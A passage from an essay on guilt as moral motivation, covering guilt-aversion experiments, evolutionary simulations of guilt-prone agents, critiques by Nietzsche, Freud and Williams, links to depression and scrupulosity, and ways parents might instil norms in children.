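3. If B chooses "Roll", he gets $10 and a die settles A's payment. She gets nothing if it shows a one, and $12 otherwise.

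Rolling the die costs B $4 and gives A $10 on average. If A gets nothing, she can't tell whether B was selfish or the roll was unlucky.

Let *τ* be the chance of rolling that B believes A had in mind when she chose. He then believes that she expected 10*τ* dollars, and if he doesn't roll, he leaves her short by that amount. He will roll if:

- 14 − *θ* × 10*τ* < 10, which means *θ* > 0.4/*τ*

If B believes A was 80% sure he would roll, he will roll if his guilt weight is above 0.5. If he believes she gave it only a 25% chance, his guilt weight has to be above 1.6. So with a guilt weight of 1, he will roll only in the first case, even though the payoffs are the same in both.

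In the basic version of the game, 44% of the Bs rolled. The As who chose "In" had expected some percentage of Bs to roll, and the researchers asked the Bs to guess that percentage. Bs who rolled guessed 54% on average, and those who didn't guessed 40%. A similar gap appeared in all five versions of the experiment.

That is what the equation predicts, but the Bs made their guesses after choosing, so their choices could have influenced their guesses rather than the reverse. A B who has just chosen to roll may assume that most people would, and that the As know it. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged that they couldn't rule this out.

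### Telling people what their partners expect

In *Testing guilt aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2010) dealt with this problem by telling the Bs what their partners expected. They asked each A for her guess, without telling her that anyone else would see it, and showed it to her partner before he decided. If guilt aversion affects the Bs' decisions, those with more trusting partners should roll more often.

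Ellingsen and colleagues reran the die game with 44 pairs and found little relation between A's guess and B's decision to roll, with a correlation of −0.07. The correlation was −0.08 in a second game, where people divided money with a stranger, and 0.09 in a third, where they decided how much of a stranger's investment to return. The researchers concluded that the earlier results may have come from people's tendency to assume that others think as they do.

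Forty-four pairs are too few to rule out a real correlation of 0.2, but the other two games had about twice as many and also showed almost no correlation. A better explanation for these results is that people may care only about expectations they consider reasonable. Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval (2023), in *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games*, cite several experiments in which people shared less when the recipient expected either very little or a great deal. An ordinary correlation can miss that pattern. It can also miss guilt aversion when people differ, because some seem to enjoy giving more than a pessimistic partner expected, and their choices could cancel out those of guilt-averse people.

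To get around the second problem, Attanasi and colleagues let each participant make their decision depend on what another player expected, and then classified each person separately. They counted 26% as guilt-averse, about twice the share who responded to beliefs in any other unselfish way.

Attanasi and colleagues also found that some people lived up to the expectations of a player who had no money at stake. The original equation can't explain this, because letting her down cost her nothing, so *G* was zero. They conclude that people feel guilt in more situations than economists had assumed. These participants may instead have just disliked doing what somebody didn't expect, which is how Theriault and colleagues explain the "sense of should".

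In games like these, researchers infer guilt from what people choose and believe. Even a clear result would not show whether B felt uneasy as he chose, calmly predicted that he would feel guilty later, or simply thought he shouldn't let A down.

### Why people keep promises

Promises had a larger effect than anything else in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment. When B could first send A a written message, the share of Bs who rolled rose from 44% to 67%. Across this version and a second with different payoffs, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise. The effect doesn't seem to depend on an audience. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind rerun, meant to remove participants' concern about what an outsider might think, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

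Guilt aversion could explain this if promises raise expectations, but Bs who had promised guessed only slightly higher than Bs who hadn't (63% against 55%). By the equation, that difference lowers the guilt weight needed for rolling from about 0.73 to 0.63, which could explain the gap only if a great many people have weights in that narrow range. Part of the gap may exist because people who already meant to roll were more willing to promise.

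Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, separated promises from expectations by switching some partners after they had exchanged messages. Some participants then faced a stranger who was counting on someone else's promise. They were less likely to keep that promise than one they had made themselves, although both kinds of partner expected about the same. Vanberg concluded that people value keeping their promises for its own sake, which fits the view that norms can motivate people as ends in themselves.

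However, just making a promise doesn't seem to be enough to change behaviour. In Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), *Broken Promises*, Bs could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and people then behaved much as they did without messages. Perhaps a ready-made promise hardly feels like giving one's word. The researchers think their results mainly support guilt aversion, and to some extent a dislike of lying.

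### Learning from guilt

The psychologist Roy Baumeister and three colleagues proposed that guilt works mainly by teaching people to behave differently next time. They argued in 2007 that full conscious emotions are usually too slow to guide people at the moment of choice. In Emotion Researcher, Michael Ent and Baumeister add that people may still get a quick automatic feeling when they consider repeating something that made them feel guilty.

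Some evidence for the theory comes from research on sadness. In 1984 Gloria Manucia and her colleagues put people in a sad mood and gave them a placebo, telling some of them that the drug would keep their mood from changing for a while. Sad people were more helpful than others only if they thought their mood could still change. They seem to have helped because they expected to feel better, not because sadness itself made them helpful. Guilt may work differently, since it includes the thought of having something to put right.

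In a more relevant experiment, Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au (2003) asked people how they felt after making a selfish offer in a bargaining game, then had them play again a week later. Most of those who had felt guilty now made a generous offer, while most of the others were selfish again. This is what the feedback theory predicts, but the people who felt guilty may have been kinder to begin with.

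People also seem to expect more guilt than they end up feeling. In an unpublished study by Ent and Baumeister, participants overestimated how guilty they would feel if they failed to reach their goals over the coming weeks. Ent and Baumeister suggest that the exaggeration is useful because it makes people try harder. But if guilt works by feedback, experience should correct the exaggeration. It may survive because people who avoid doing something wrong never find out how bad they would have felt.

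### Making people feel guilty

Other psychologists have made people feel guilty and then given them a chance to help. In 1972 Dennis Regan and his colleagues had a man in a shopping centre ask women to take his photograph. The camera didn't work, and he let some of the women think they had broken it. Shortly afterwards, each woman passed another woman whose groceries were falling out of a torn bag. Of those who thought they had broken the camera, 55% told her about the bag, compared with 15% of the others.

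Later results are less impressive. *The association between guilt and prosocial behavior* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2019) combined studies from 1990 to 2017 in Chinese and English. In experiments that induced guilt, guilty participants were more helpful than comparison participants by 0.24 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen guilty participant would be more helpful than a randomly chosen comparison participant about 57% of the time.

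The effect was 0.47 when guilty people could help the person they had harmed, but only 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero, when they could help only somebody else. In experiments by Ilona de Hooge and her colleagues (2011), guilty participants gave more to their victim, but mostly by giving less to a third person rather than keeping less for themselves. Guilt seems to make people want to repair a particular harm much more than it makes them kinder in general.

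Studies that measured guilt without inducing it found a stronger connection. Tang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.36 between guilt and helpfulness, equivalent to a difference of almost 0.8 standard deviations. Part of this correlation probably comes from the method, since many studies relied on people's own reports of both. Someone who likes to think of herself as conscientious may say she feels guilty easily and helps a lot.

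All these experiments concern guilt about something already done. They show that this guilt can change what people do, but a woman who is considering keeping a wallet has nothing to make up for yet.

### Intending and doing

Most of the evidence on foreseen feelings comes from questionnaires about health, and concerns regret. Noel Brewer and his colleagues (2016) combined 81 studies in which people said how much they would regret something, such as not getting vaccinated. Expected regret had a correlation of 0.50 with what people intended to do and 0.29 with what they did. It therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in intentions and a twelfth of the variation in behaviour.

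These figures may not apply to guilt. A person who skips a vaccination may regret it only because she gets ill, without feeling guilty. Brewer and colleagues found that other unpleasant feelings generally predicted behaviour less well than regret did, so the figures for guilt may be lower. But guilt might matter more in moral decisions than in decisions about one's own health.

A correlation also doesn't show that expecting regret makes people act. Someone who already intends to get vaccinated will naturally say that she would regret not doing it. Ronan O'Carroll and his colleagues (2016) tested for a causal effect in a trial with more than 14,000 people in Scotland. They asked some participants how much they would regret not registering as organ donors. Those participants were slightly less likely to register than people who received no questionnaire.

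Interventions that change people's intentions change their behaviour less. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments on various kinds of behaviour and found that interventions that raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed behaviour by 0.36. This matters for research on guilt because many studies measure only intentions or combine them with behaviour. For example, *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 studies of advertisements and other messages that appeal to guilt. Its seven kinds of outcome included attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour, so an overall average is weak evidence of what people went on to do.

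### Whether it has to hurt

Someone who predicts she would feel guilty tomorrow may be calm today. To find out whether present discomfort itself restrains people, researchers have to change the discomfort without changing the prediction.

In 1971, Richard Dienstbier and Pamela Munter came close to testing whether foreseen guilt changes what people do. They gave students a placebo pill and later a chance to cheat on a test. They told some students that the pill might cause a pounding heart and sweaty palms, and others that it might make them yawn. Students in the first group cheated more. They probably felt nervous about cheating, as most people would, but blamed the pill for it. They had as much reason as the others to think that cheating was wrong and that they would feel guilty later.

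This is some of the best evidence for Greenspan's view that present discomfort is part of what motivates people. But it is a single old experiment, and attempts to repeat similar ones have had mixed results. The students may also have been afraid of getting caught, in which case the pill weakened fear rather than guilt.

Brain scans give weaker support. In 2011 Luke Chang and his colleagues scanned people who were deciding how much money to return to a partner. When participants returned as much as they thought the partner expected, the insula and some other regions were more active. This is consistent with a twinge of guilt, since the insula is active in many unpleasant states. But it is also active during many other mental tasks, and the scans can't show that guilt caused anyone to return the money.

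The prospect of a pleasant feeling, such as pride, may also change what people do. In an experiment by Vanessa Patrick and her colleagues (2009), people sat in front of a chocolate cake and thought about either how proud they would be if they resisted it or how ashamed they would be if they didn't. Those who thought about pride ate less. Patrick and colleagues suggest that thinking about shame drew attention to the cake. This complicates Greenspan's view that discomfort is effective because it holds attention, since it may hold attention on the temptation as well as on the reason to resist.

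Claudia Schneider and her colleagues (2017) compared pride with guilt directly. People who thought about how proud they would feel after doing something good for the environment reported stronger intentions to do so than people who thought about how guilty they would feel for doing nothing. This experiment measured only intentions, and the other study was about eating cake, which isn't a moral wrong. Both studies compare pride in doing something good with a bad feeling about failing to, so they don't show that pride would stop anyone from stealing, since people have less reason to be proud of not stealing.

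### Simulated agents that pay for defecting

Guilt could be useful even if it has little effect on any one decision. Some researchers have therefore used computer simulations and mathematical models to study whether it could survive in a population. In both, simple agents play a game repeatedly and copy successful strategies, which then spread.

The usual game is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

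Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and a colleague added guilt to this game in 2017. Their agents count their own defections. When the count reaches a threshold, a guilt-prone agent reduces its own payoff, which represents an apology or self-punishment, and may switch to cooperating. Suppose, in a simplified version with ten rounds, that every agent starts by defecting. A guilt-prone agent then reduces its payoff by *c* and cooperates from the second round on. A "faker" takes the same reduction after every defection but keeps defecting.

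| First agent | Second agent | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guilt | No guilt | 10 | 10 |
| Guilt whatever the other does | No guilt | 1 − *c* | 46 |
| Guilt only if the other pays too | No guilt | 10 | 10 |
| Guilt only if the other pays too | The same | 28 − *c* | 28 − *c* |
| Guilt only if the other pays too | Faker | 1 − *c* | 46 − 10*c* |

Agents that feel guilty whatever their partner does get exploited and die out. Agents that accept a guilt penalty only if a defecting partner also accepts one do much better. In this example, a population of them can keep out agents without guilt as long as the penalty is below 18. It can keep out fakers if the penalty is above 2, because fakers incur it ten times. Pereira and his colleagues found the same general contrast in their full model, in which cooperation could thrive only when guilt depended on how the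 partner behaved.

Sarita Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor (2018) modelled a slightly different role for guilt. Their agents sometimes defect by mistake, and an apology can persuade the partner to keep cooperating. Guilt makes the apology more believable or makes it a greater sacrifice. They found that guilt was most likely to evolve when agents dealt with each other for a long time, apologies required little or moderate sacrifice, and guilt was hard to fake.

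Guilt also survives more easily when agents interact mainly with their neighbours. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, a 2025 journal article, compares mixed populations with networks. On networks, guilt-prone agents can form clusters and mostly meet each other, so guilt survives over a wider range of costs. Even agents that feel guilty without checking on their partners can survive there, though they are easy to exploit elsewhere.

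In most of these models, guilt benefits an agent because of how other agents respond to it. This fits Deem and Ramsey's account of how guilt evolved. They think that if guilt appeared before our ancestors could keep track of one another's reputations, it would have been bad for individuals and probably spread because it was good for groups, but if it appeared later, it could have benefited the individuals who felt it.

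### Rules without guilt

A programmer can get an agent to follow norms without giving it guilt. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes a simulated rescue vehicle whose user has told it to fetch a man called John. The map includes danger zones, which the vehicle has a norm to avoid, and other people who need help.

In one version, danger lowers the program's score. The program adds 100 points for each person rescued and subtracts 100 for each death and smaller amounts for time and danger. It will drive through a danger zone if the total comes out higher. In another version, the norm is a constraint. Before each move, the program checks whether a different move would avoid the danger, and if so, makes that move instead. A third version also protects the commitment to John. It won't detour to pick up a woman called Sheila if John's time would run out, but once it has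 John, it can go and get somebody else.

The economists' guilt resembles the first version, because enough money can always outweigh it. Suppose B has a guilt weight of 1 and believes that A was 80% sure he would roll. The guilt from not rolling would be as bad for him as losing $8, so he will give up $4 to roll. But if not rolling paid him $19, he would choose not to roll. By contrast, no amount of money can outweigh a constraint as long as there is an acceptable alternative.

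These constraints don't specify what to do after a breach. The rescue vehicle has no rule for making amends after failing John, whereas in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, guilt leads agents to repair the harm after a mistake. But a programmer could add a rule such as "apologise after an error, and compensate the other party", which might lead to the same repair without any penalty that works like guilt.

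### What a cost in a model can't show

The simulations show when a tendency to penalise oneself for wrongdoing is worth having. This partly explains why anybody would have an emotion that makes them confess and accept punishment. But it doesn't show that the penalty has to be *felt*. In the models, *c* is just a number subtracted from an agent's score, and it could equally stand for a fine, a gift or an hour spent apologising.

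The same goes for the guilt weight in the economists' equation. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that their formula describes what the player tries to achieve, not a utility he "experienced", because he may never learn what the other player expected or even how the game ended. A man who winces at the thought of letting A down could have the same weight as a man who calmly makes it his policy not to.

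Most of the simulated agents follow fixed strategies and don't foresee anything. Strategies that leave agents worse off disappear because other agents stop copying them. So the models provide little evidence about anticipatory guilt.

The best reason to think that feeling matters comes from the economist Robert Frank. As Deem and Ramsey explain, he thought that emotions like guilt show in the face and body in ways that are hard to fake, so other people can tell who is likely to keep an agreement. If real guilt produces those signs in humans, then the feeling helps make apologies believable. But in the models, the signs only need to be reliable, so an agent that blushed whenever it defected would do just as well even if it felt nothing.

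The simulations also can't test Greenspan's idea that discomfort holds people's attention, because the simulated agents have nothing to distract them. To test it, researchers would have to build agents with limited attention and several competing goals. Even then, the researchers could show only that something has to keep bringing the norm back to mind, and a signal that causes no discomfort might do that too.

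## What guilt costs, and how moral motivation might be instilled

If a painless signal could keep a norm in mind, many people would probably prefer it to guilt. Guilt can last long after someone has put things right, and people sometimes get rid of it without treating anybody better. Some critics go further and see a conscience that relies on guilt as a kind of damage.

### Nietzsche, Freud and Williams

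Friedrich Nietzsche, in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), described bad conscience as an illness that people caught when conquerors forced them to live in states. He thought they had previously enjoyed attacking and persecuting one another. When the state punished them for it, the instinct remained and they turned it on themselves, like a caged animal that injures itself on the bars.

Nietzsche also thought that the idea of guilt grew out of the idea of debt, and German has one word, *Schuld*, for both. An ordinary debt ends when somebody pays it. But in his account, people came to believe that they owed something to their ancestors, then to their gods, and finally to a God they could never repay. He preferred the Greeks, who could blame the gods for a terrible act by explaining it as a fit of folly that a god had sent.

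This history is mostly guesswork, and even if guilt began as cruelty, it could still be useful now. Nietzsche's more lasting point is that if guilt satisfies a wish to hurt somebody, we have no reason to expect it to be proportionate to the wrong. A woman who kept a wallet and later posted it back with an apology might go on tormenting herself for years.

Sigmund Freud agreed that guilt is aggression turned inward. In *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), he described it as developing in two stages. In the first, a small child is afraid of losing her parents' love, and "bad" means whatever might make them stop loving her. Freud thought many adults never get past this stage, and will do what they like if they are sure nobody will find out. In the second stage, the child takes her parents' authority into herself as the *superego*, a part of the mind that watches and condemns the rest.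 She can't hide anything from it, so wanting to do wrong becomes as bad as doing it.

On this account, the woman who hands in the wallet may still feel guilty, because part of her wanted the eighty pounds. Freud thought that holding back an aggressive impulse makes the superego harsher, which would explain why very good people often feel the most guilt. He concluded that civilisation makes people less happy by increasing their sense of guilt.

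Freud's theory is difficult to test because he thought that both strict and indulgent parents could produce a strict conscience. In his view, an indulged child has nobody to be angry with except herself. Norrie also mentions the legal philosopher Jeffrie Murphy's objection that if conscience consists of parents' commands, it is hard to see how anyone could decide on moral grounds that her parents were wrong.

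Bernard Williams objected more to guilt's narrowness than to its pain. He thought that modern people confuse ethics with what he called the "morality system", which is preoccupied with obligation, blame and whether an act was voluntary. Guilt is the typical reaction of people inside this system, and as Herdt notes, Williams thought that someone who never felt it or anything like it would not belong. People inside the system consider whether a thief chose to steal, but not how he became a person who would. Through guilt, the thief recognises that he did wrong, whereas shame might lead him to ask what he has become and how he now stands with other people. Williams wrote that guilt can be understood through shame, but not through guilt alone.

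Harcourt thinks philosophers exaggerate this contrast, but one of his examples shows how narrow guilt can be. He makes one last ferry trip in Venice after his pass has run out, without buying a ticket. He suspects everyone who boards of being an inspector, but doesn't think about the other passengers or the ferry company's finances. He insists that this is guilt and not merely a fear of getting caught. If he is right, guilt needn't involve any concern for whoever might have lost by the act, which is a problem for people who defend guilt as a form of such concern.

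### Guilt for people who aren't perfect

The usual defence of guilt compares it with shame. June Tangney asked people to describe experiences of both. They tended to condemn their whole selves and worry about what others thought of them when they talked about shame, but to focus on one act and its effect on someone when they talked about guilt. Making up for one act is easier than changing one's whole self, so guilt should lead to apology and repair more often than shame does.

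Tangney and her colleagues have some evidence that this matters outside the laboratory. In their 2014 study of 476 jail inmates, those more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in their first year after release. Shame had mixed effects. Inmates prone to shame tended to blame other people, and those who did so reoffended more, but shame without this blaming seemed to make reoffending less likely.

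Greenspan and Herdt both defend guilt as part of imperfect virtue. Greenspan argues that guilt shows a wrongdoer now sides with the standard he broke. Herdt looks at how people become good. A perfectly kind person would help a stranger "because she was cold", without thinking about duty. But most people's sympathy runs out, and Herdt borrows the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff's idea that duty is something to fall back on when it does.

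Herdt's account also suggests an answer to Williams, because people need the language of guilt and obligation to draw Mill's distinction between acting wrongly and falling short of an ideal. A non-swimmer who doesn't jump into a raging river to save a drowning man doesn't deserve blame, but someone who taunts him from the bank does.

Herdt would still keep a place for shame, because sometimes a person really has become cruel or dishonest, and regretting one act doesn't address that. She thinks religious practices of repentance can help by letting people admit this while assuring them that they are still loved. Her argument is theological and hasn't been tested as a treatment, but it would explain why guilt does less harm where people can expect forgiveness.

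The pain of guilt may even benefit the person who feels it if, as Frank suggested, it helps others trust him. The blog post *Guilt* imagines a lawyer who attracts clients because a small angel on his shoulder gives him electric shocks whenever he cheats. But this is a better reason to want a conscience that others can see than one that hurts in private or keeps hurting after he has made amends.

### How much guilt has to do with depression

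Kim, Thibodeau and Jorgensen (2011), in *Shame, guilt, and depressive symptoms*, combined 108 studies of 22,411 people. Depressive symptoms had a correlation of 0.43 with shame and 0.28 with guilt, which correspond to about 18% and 8% of the variation in symptoms. But some kinds of guilt had correlations close to that of shame, at 0.39 for exaggerated guilt about events people couldn't control and 0.42 for guilt that wasn't about anything in particular. *Shame-proneness, guilt-proneness and anxiety symptoms* (2018) reports similar results for anxiety, with generally medium-sized associations for shame and small ones for guilt.

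Depression questionnaires explain part of this. *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression* points out that doctors use exaggerated guilt, but not exaggerated shame, as a symptom to diagnose depression. Some questionnaires therefore ask about guilt. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between guilt and depression with questionnaires that asked about guilt, and 0.21 with those that didn't.

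Guilt questionnaires can bias the result in the opposite direction. The best-known one, Tangney's Test of Self-Conscious Affect, describes everyday situations and asks how likely people are to react in various ways. In one, you realise that you have stood up a friend for lunch. Thinking "I'm inconsiderate" counts towards your shame score, while thinking that you should make it up to your friend as soon as possible counts towards your guilt score, even though you could think this without feeling bad.

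Researchers often also remove from the guilt scores whatever they share with the shame scores. *Individual Differences in Emotion Regulation, Childhood Trauma and Proneness to Shame* did this with adolescents, whose guilt and shame scores correlated at 0.40. The adjusted guilt scores correlated at −0.18 with depression and hardly at all with anxiety, while the adjusted shame scores correlated at 0.41 with depression and 0.31 with anxiety. So adolescents who scored high on guilt but not on shame were, if anything, slightly less depressed. But this adjustment may also remove much of what makes guilt painful.

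This is a serious problem for anyone who cites these results in support of Greenspan, because her theory requires guilt to be a discomfort. Harman, who says he doesn't feel guilty, could get a high guilt score if he always apologised promptly. The results suggest that being inclined to make amends is harmless, but they provide much less evidence about whether feeling bad is harmless.

It is also unclear whether guilt or depression comes first. In *Within Person Changes in Parenting Guilt Predict Symptom Course in Mothers*, a study of mothers with past or current depression, a mother's symptoms tended to get worse after she felt guiltier than usual about her parenting, but worse symptoms didn't predict more guilt later. By contrast, in *Guilt Proneness and Shame Proneness Differentially Relate to Sex Disparity in Depression*, a study of Chinese adolescents, two measures of guilt-proneness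 correlated with later symptoms at only −0.09 and −0.04, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 for shame-proneness. The results may differ because the mothers already felt guilty, whereas guilt-proneness concerns how people would react if they did something wrong.

Orth (2006), in *Self-conscious emotions and depression*, proposes that shame leads to depression because it makes people ruminate. If so, guilt should be most dangerous when the person has nothing to repair and can only ruminate. That fits the high correlations for guilt about uncontrollable events and guilt about nothing in particular.

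### When guilt won't stop

Martin Luther said he lived irreproachably as a monk and still had "a most unquiet conscience". Confession didn't help, because he was always afraid he had missed a sin. Clinicians would now call this *scrupulosity*, an obsessive fear of having sinned or done wrong, and they usually treat it as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder. The fear needn't be religious. A scrupulous driver might keep going back to check that she hasn't hit a cyclist.

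Many scrupulous people believe that a bad thought is morally as bad as acting on it, which is very close to Freud's description of the superego. Reassurance calms them only briefly, so therapists often ask them to leave a doubt unresolved, for example by not confessing again, until the anxiety fades by itself. Jesse Summers and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Clean Hands?* (2019) that scrupulous people's moral judgements are largely a response to their own anxiety. If so, their extra guilt doesn't make them better at telling right from wrong.

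Scrupulosity shows that a stronger sense of guilt doesn't always mean a better conscience. There is little good evidence on whether teaching children guilt makes them ill, and scrupulosity doesn't show that it does. Herdt cites research in which American Catholics and Jews, despite the stereotypes, didn't feel guilt more intensely than other religious groups, although people who were more religious did report more guilt.

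### Parents who use guilt to get their way

Maya's father made her feel guilty by pointing out that Leo was crying because she had hit him. Suppose that ten years later she wants to give up the piano, and he tells her that after everything he has sacrificed for her lessons, she is breaking his heart. He is using guilt again, but this time to get his own way.

Psychologists who study *guilt induction* as a form of control usually mean the second kind. *From parental psychological control to hidden emotional pressure* describes parents who stress their own sacrifice, disappointment or suffering, so that the child feels responsible for their emotions and doesn't learn how her actions affect other people. But the two kinds aren't always easy to tell apart. *Where Do the Cultural Differences in Dynamics of Controlling Parenting Lie?* calls guilt induction a mixed blessing, because children can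 learn from it what their family expects of them but can also come to think that their parents will love them less if they don't comply.

Wong and Rote (2025), in *How parents leverage guilt and pride*, asked 142 young people in the United States and 124 in Hong Kong how their parents had used guilt and pride. In both places, those whose parents had made them feel guilty about personal matters, such as their choice of friends or clothes, reported a worse relationship with their parents. Guilt about other matters, including harm to other people, was associated with a worse relationship only in the American group. Being made to feel proud was associated with a better relationship in both places, whatever the pride was about. The participants relied on memory, and people who get on badly with their parents may remember more guilt.

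Another study, *Maternal Psychological Control and Children's Sociobehavioral Adjustment Problems*, avoided this problem by observing 436 children, aged about ten, as they discussed disagreements with their mothers. Children whose mothers used more guilt or more shame were more disruptive, and those whose mothers used more shame also had more trouble getting on with others. But a mother may resort to guilt because her child is already disruptive.

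Van Eickels, Siegel and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence in *The parent–child relationship and child shame and guilt*, which combines 65 samples with 19,144 participants in total. They sorted guilt questionnaires into measures of adaptive guilt, such as Tangney's, and measures of maladaptive guilt, such as one on how often people feel guilty. They also sorted parenting into positive (such as warm or supportive) and dysfunctional (such as harsh or rejecting).

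| Correlation with | Positive parenting | Dysfunctional parenting |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive guilt | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Maladaptive guilt | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Shame | −0.12 | 0.18 |

These correlations are small, with the largest accounting for only about 3% of the variation, and results varied a lot between studies. They also cover parenting in general, not just guilt induction. Still, the first two rows suggest that guilt that makes people want to repair things and guilt that just lingers may have different origins. Averaging the two would make parenting appear to hardly matter.

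### Getting rid of guilt without doing better

Guilt can make people apologise, but it also gives them a motive to avoid whoever reminds them of what they did. In 1967 Jonathan Freedman and his colleagues found that people who had just done something wrong were more willing than others to do a favour, but seemed reluctant if it meant meeting the person they had harmed. In later experiments guilt mostly benefited the victim, which seems to conflict with this finding. The results may depend on whether people can make amends without an awkward meeting. The woman who kept the wallet might find it easier to post the money back than to knock on the owner's door.

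People can also decide that the victim deserved it. Keith Davis and Edward Jones (1960) had students read a harsh assessment of another student aloud to him. Those who had freely agreed to do this, and didn't expect a chance to take it back, came to like him less. They had hurt somebody for no good reason, and it was more comfortable to think badly of him than of themselves.

It is even easier to avoid finding out that there is a victim. Jason Dana and his colleagues (2007) let people choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 each. When people could see both payments, 74% chose the even split. In another version, they saw only their own payments and had to click a button to see the stranger's. Clicking was free, yet 44% didn't do it. Among people in this version who had the same two options as the first group, only 38% chose the even split. The groups were small, but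 the result fits ordinary experience. Someone who takes the cash out of a wallet without looking at the driving licence doesn't have to picture the owner's face.

None of these experiments cleanly separates guilt from shame or embarrassment, but they are a problem for the idea that discomfort works by holding a person's attention. Discomfort may hold attention well when there is an obvious way to put things right, but otherwise drive it elsewhere.

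### Complying with a norm and observing it

Parents and teachers need some idea of what they are trying to instil. The philosopher of education Thomas Green, in *Voices* (1999), distinguished *complying* with a norm, which is just doing what it requires, from *observing* it, which includes feeling bound by it. In DRMacIver's example from *Feeling Good About Being Good*, someone who tells the truth because lying tends to go wrong is complying with a norm of honesty, while someone who would feel guilty about lying is observing it.

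Green thought that people acquire a norm when it shapes the emotions with which they judge themselves, including pride and joy as well as guilt and shame. Without these emotions, he said, the norm will vanish and only the behaviour will be left. This is a claim about what it is to have a norm, and it follows partly from his definition. But it is useful for comparing methods of instilling norms, because it leads us to ask what a child will still care about when the adult has gone.

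Suppose that Maya's father wants her to stop hitting Leo. He could rely on any of these:

| Method | What he might tell her | What it may leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | "Hit him again and I'll take the train away." | A wish not to get caught |
| Guilt tied to the person harmed | "He's crying because you hit him." | Discomfort at the thought of hurting him |
| Pride in a standard | "You're a sister who looks after him." | A wish to live up to this |
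| Understanding of reasons | "If hitting were all right, he could hit you for your toys." | A way to judge new cases |

**Fear of punishment** produces compliance, and sometimes that is enough. A child who stays out of the road because she is afraid of her father is still safe. But punishment can also replace a better motive. In 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections at those six roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Apparently, the parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, but came to see lateness as something they could buy. A heavier fine might have worked, but only while the centres charged it.

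**Guilt tied to the person harmed** comes closer to getting people to observe a moral rule, because Leo can be hurt whether or not anyone is watching. There is reasonable evidence for explaining to children how their actions harm others, though most of it is correlational. Vaish's experiments suggest also giving the child a way to repair the harm. Adults who can't repair it may avoid the victim or brood. No long-term study seems to have tested this advice. This kind of guilt is also less useful when there is no obvious victim, as when someone underpays her taxes.

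**Pride in a standard** can cover those cases, since a person can be proud of being honest with anyone, including the tax office. Some experimental evidence supports encouraging it. In 1980 Joan Grusec and Erica Redler got children to share and then told some of them that they were the kind of person who likes to help others. Eight-year-olds who heard this were more generous later than those the researchers had only praised for sharing.

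A failure may then seem to be a failure of the whole self, which is how Tangney describes shame. Emily Foster-Hanson and her colleagues (2020) asked some four- and five-year-olds to "be helpers" and others "to help". When things went wrong, the children asked to "be helpers" were more discouraged. So it may be better to praise a child's character when she succeeds and to talk about the particular act when she fails. This is an inference from short experiments, and nobody has shown that the approach produces better adults.

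**Understanding of reasons** is the only one of these methods that lets a child criticise the norms she has learned. Adults could have used fear, guilt or pride to teach Huckleberry Finn to report a runaway slave. But understanding may not move people much. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) found that 60% of the ethics professors who answered their survey thought it was bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, not far below the 45% of professors outside philosophy.

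Arguments can have some effect, though. Schwitzgebel and two colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 1,332 students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. In the meat group, the share of campus food purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% in the charity group. Students could also watch a video about their subject, so emotion may have contributed to the effect.

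A parent can use several of these methods at once, and the main reason to do so is that they have different weaknesses. If Maya feels bad about hurting Leo and also understands why hitting is wrong, she can more easily notice when she feels guilty for no good reason.

### When to say 'must'

Since "must" rules out the alternatives and "ought" only recommends, a flat "must" seems best for forbidding acts that are seriously wrong, easy to recognise and always avoidable. "You mustn't hit Leo" is a good example because Maya can comply completely, knows when she has failed, and doesn't have to work anything out while she is angry. An adult can use the word on herself for the same reason. Telling herself "I mustn't keep this" stops the finder from reopening the question every time she remembers her electricity bill.

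"Ought" seems better than "must" for kindness, generosity and other things that people can always do more of. A child who believes she *must* be as kind as possible can never finish meeting that obligation, and if she is inclined to scrupulosity, she may never feel she has done enough. These recommendations follow from what the words mean and what is known about guilt, but nobody has tested them by comparing children taught with different verbs.

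A softer verb may not make much difference by itself. *Where Do the Cultural Differences in Dynamics of Controlling Parenting Lie?* gives "you should" as an example of forceful parental language, alongside threats that begin "you have to, otherwise". How an adult explains a limit may matter more. In 1984 Richard Koestner and his colleagues asked six- and seven-year-olds to paint a picture without making a mess. They told some of the children only what they had to do. They set the others the same limits, but acknowledged that it can be fun to slop the paint around and explained why the materials had to stay clean. When the children were later free to do as they liked, those who had only been told what to do spent less time painting. Enjoying painting is not the same as caring about right and wrong, but the experiment suggests that adults can be firm about a rule without spoiling a child's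 own interest in an activity.
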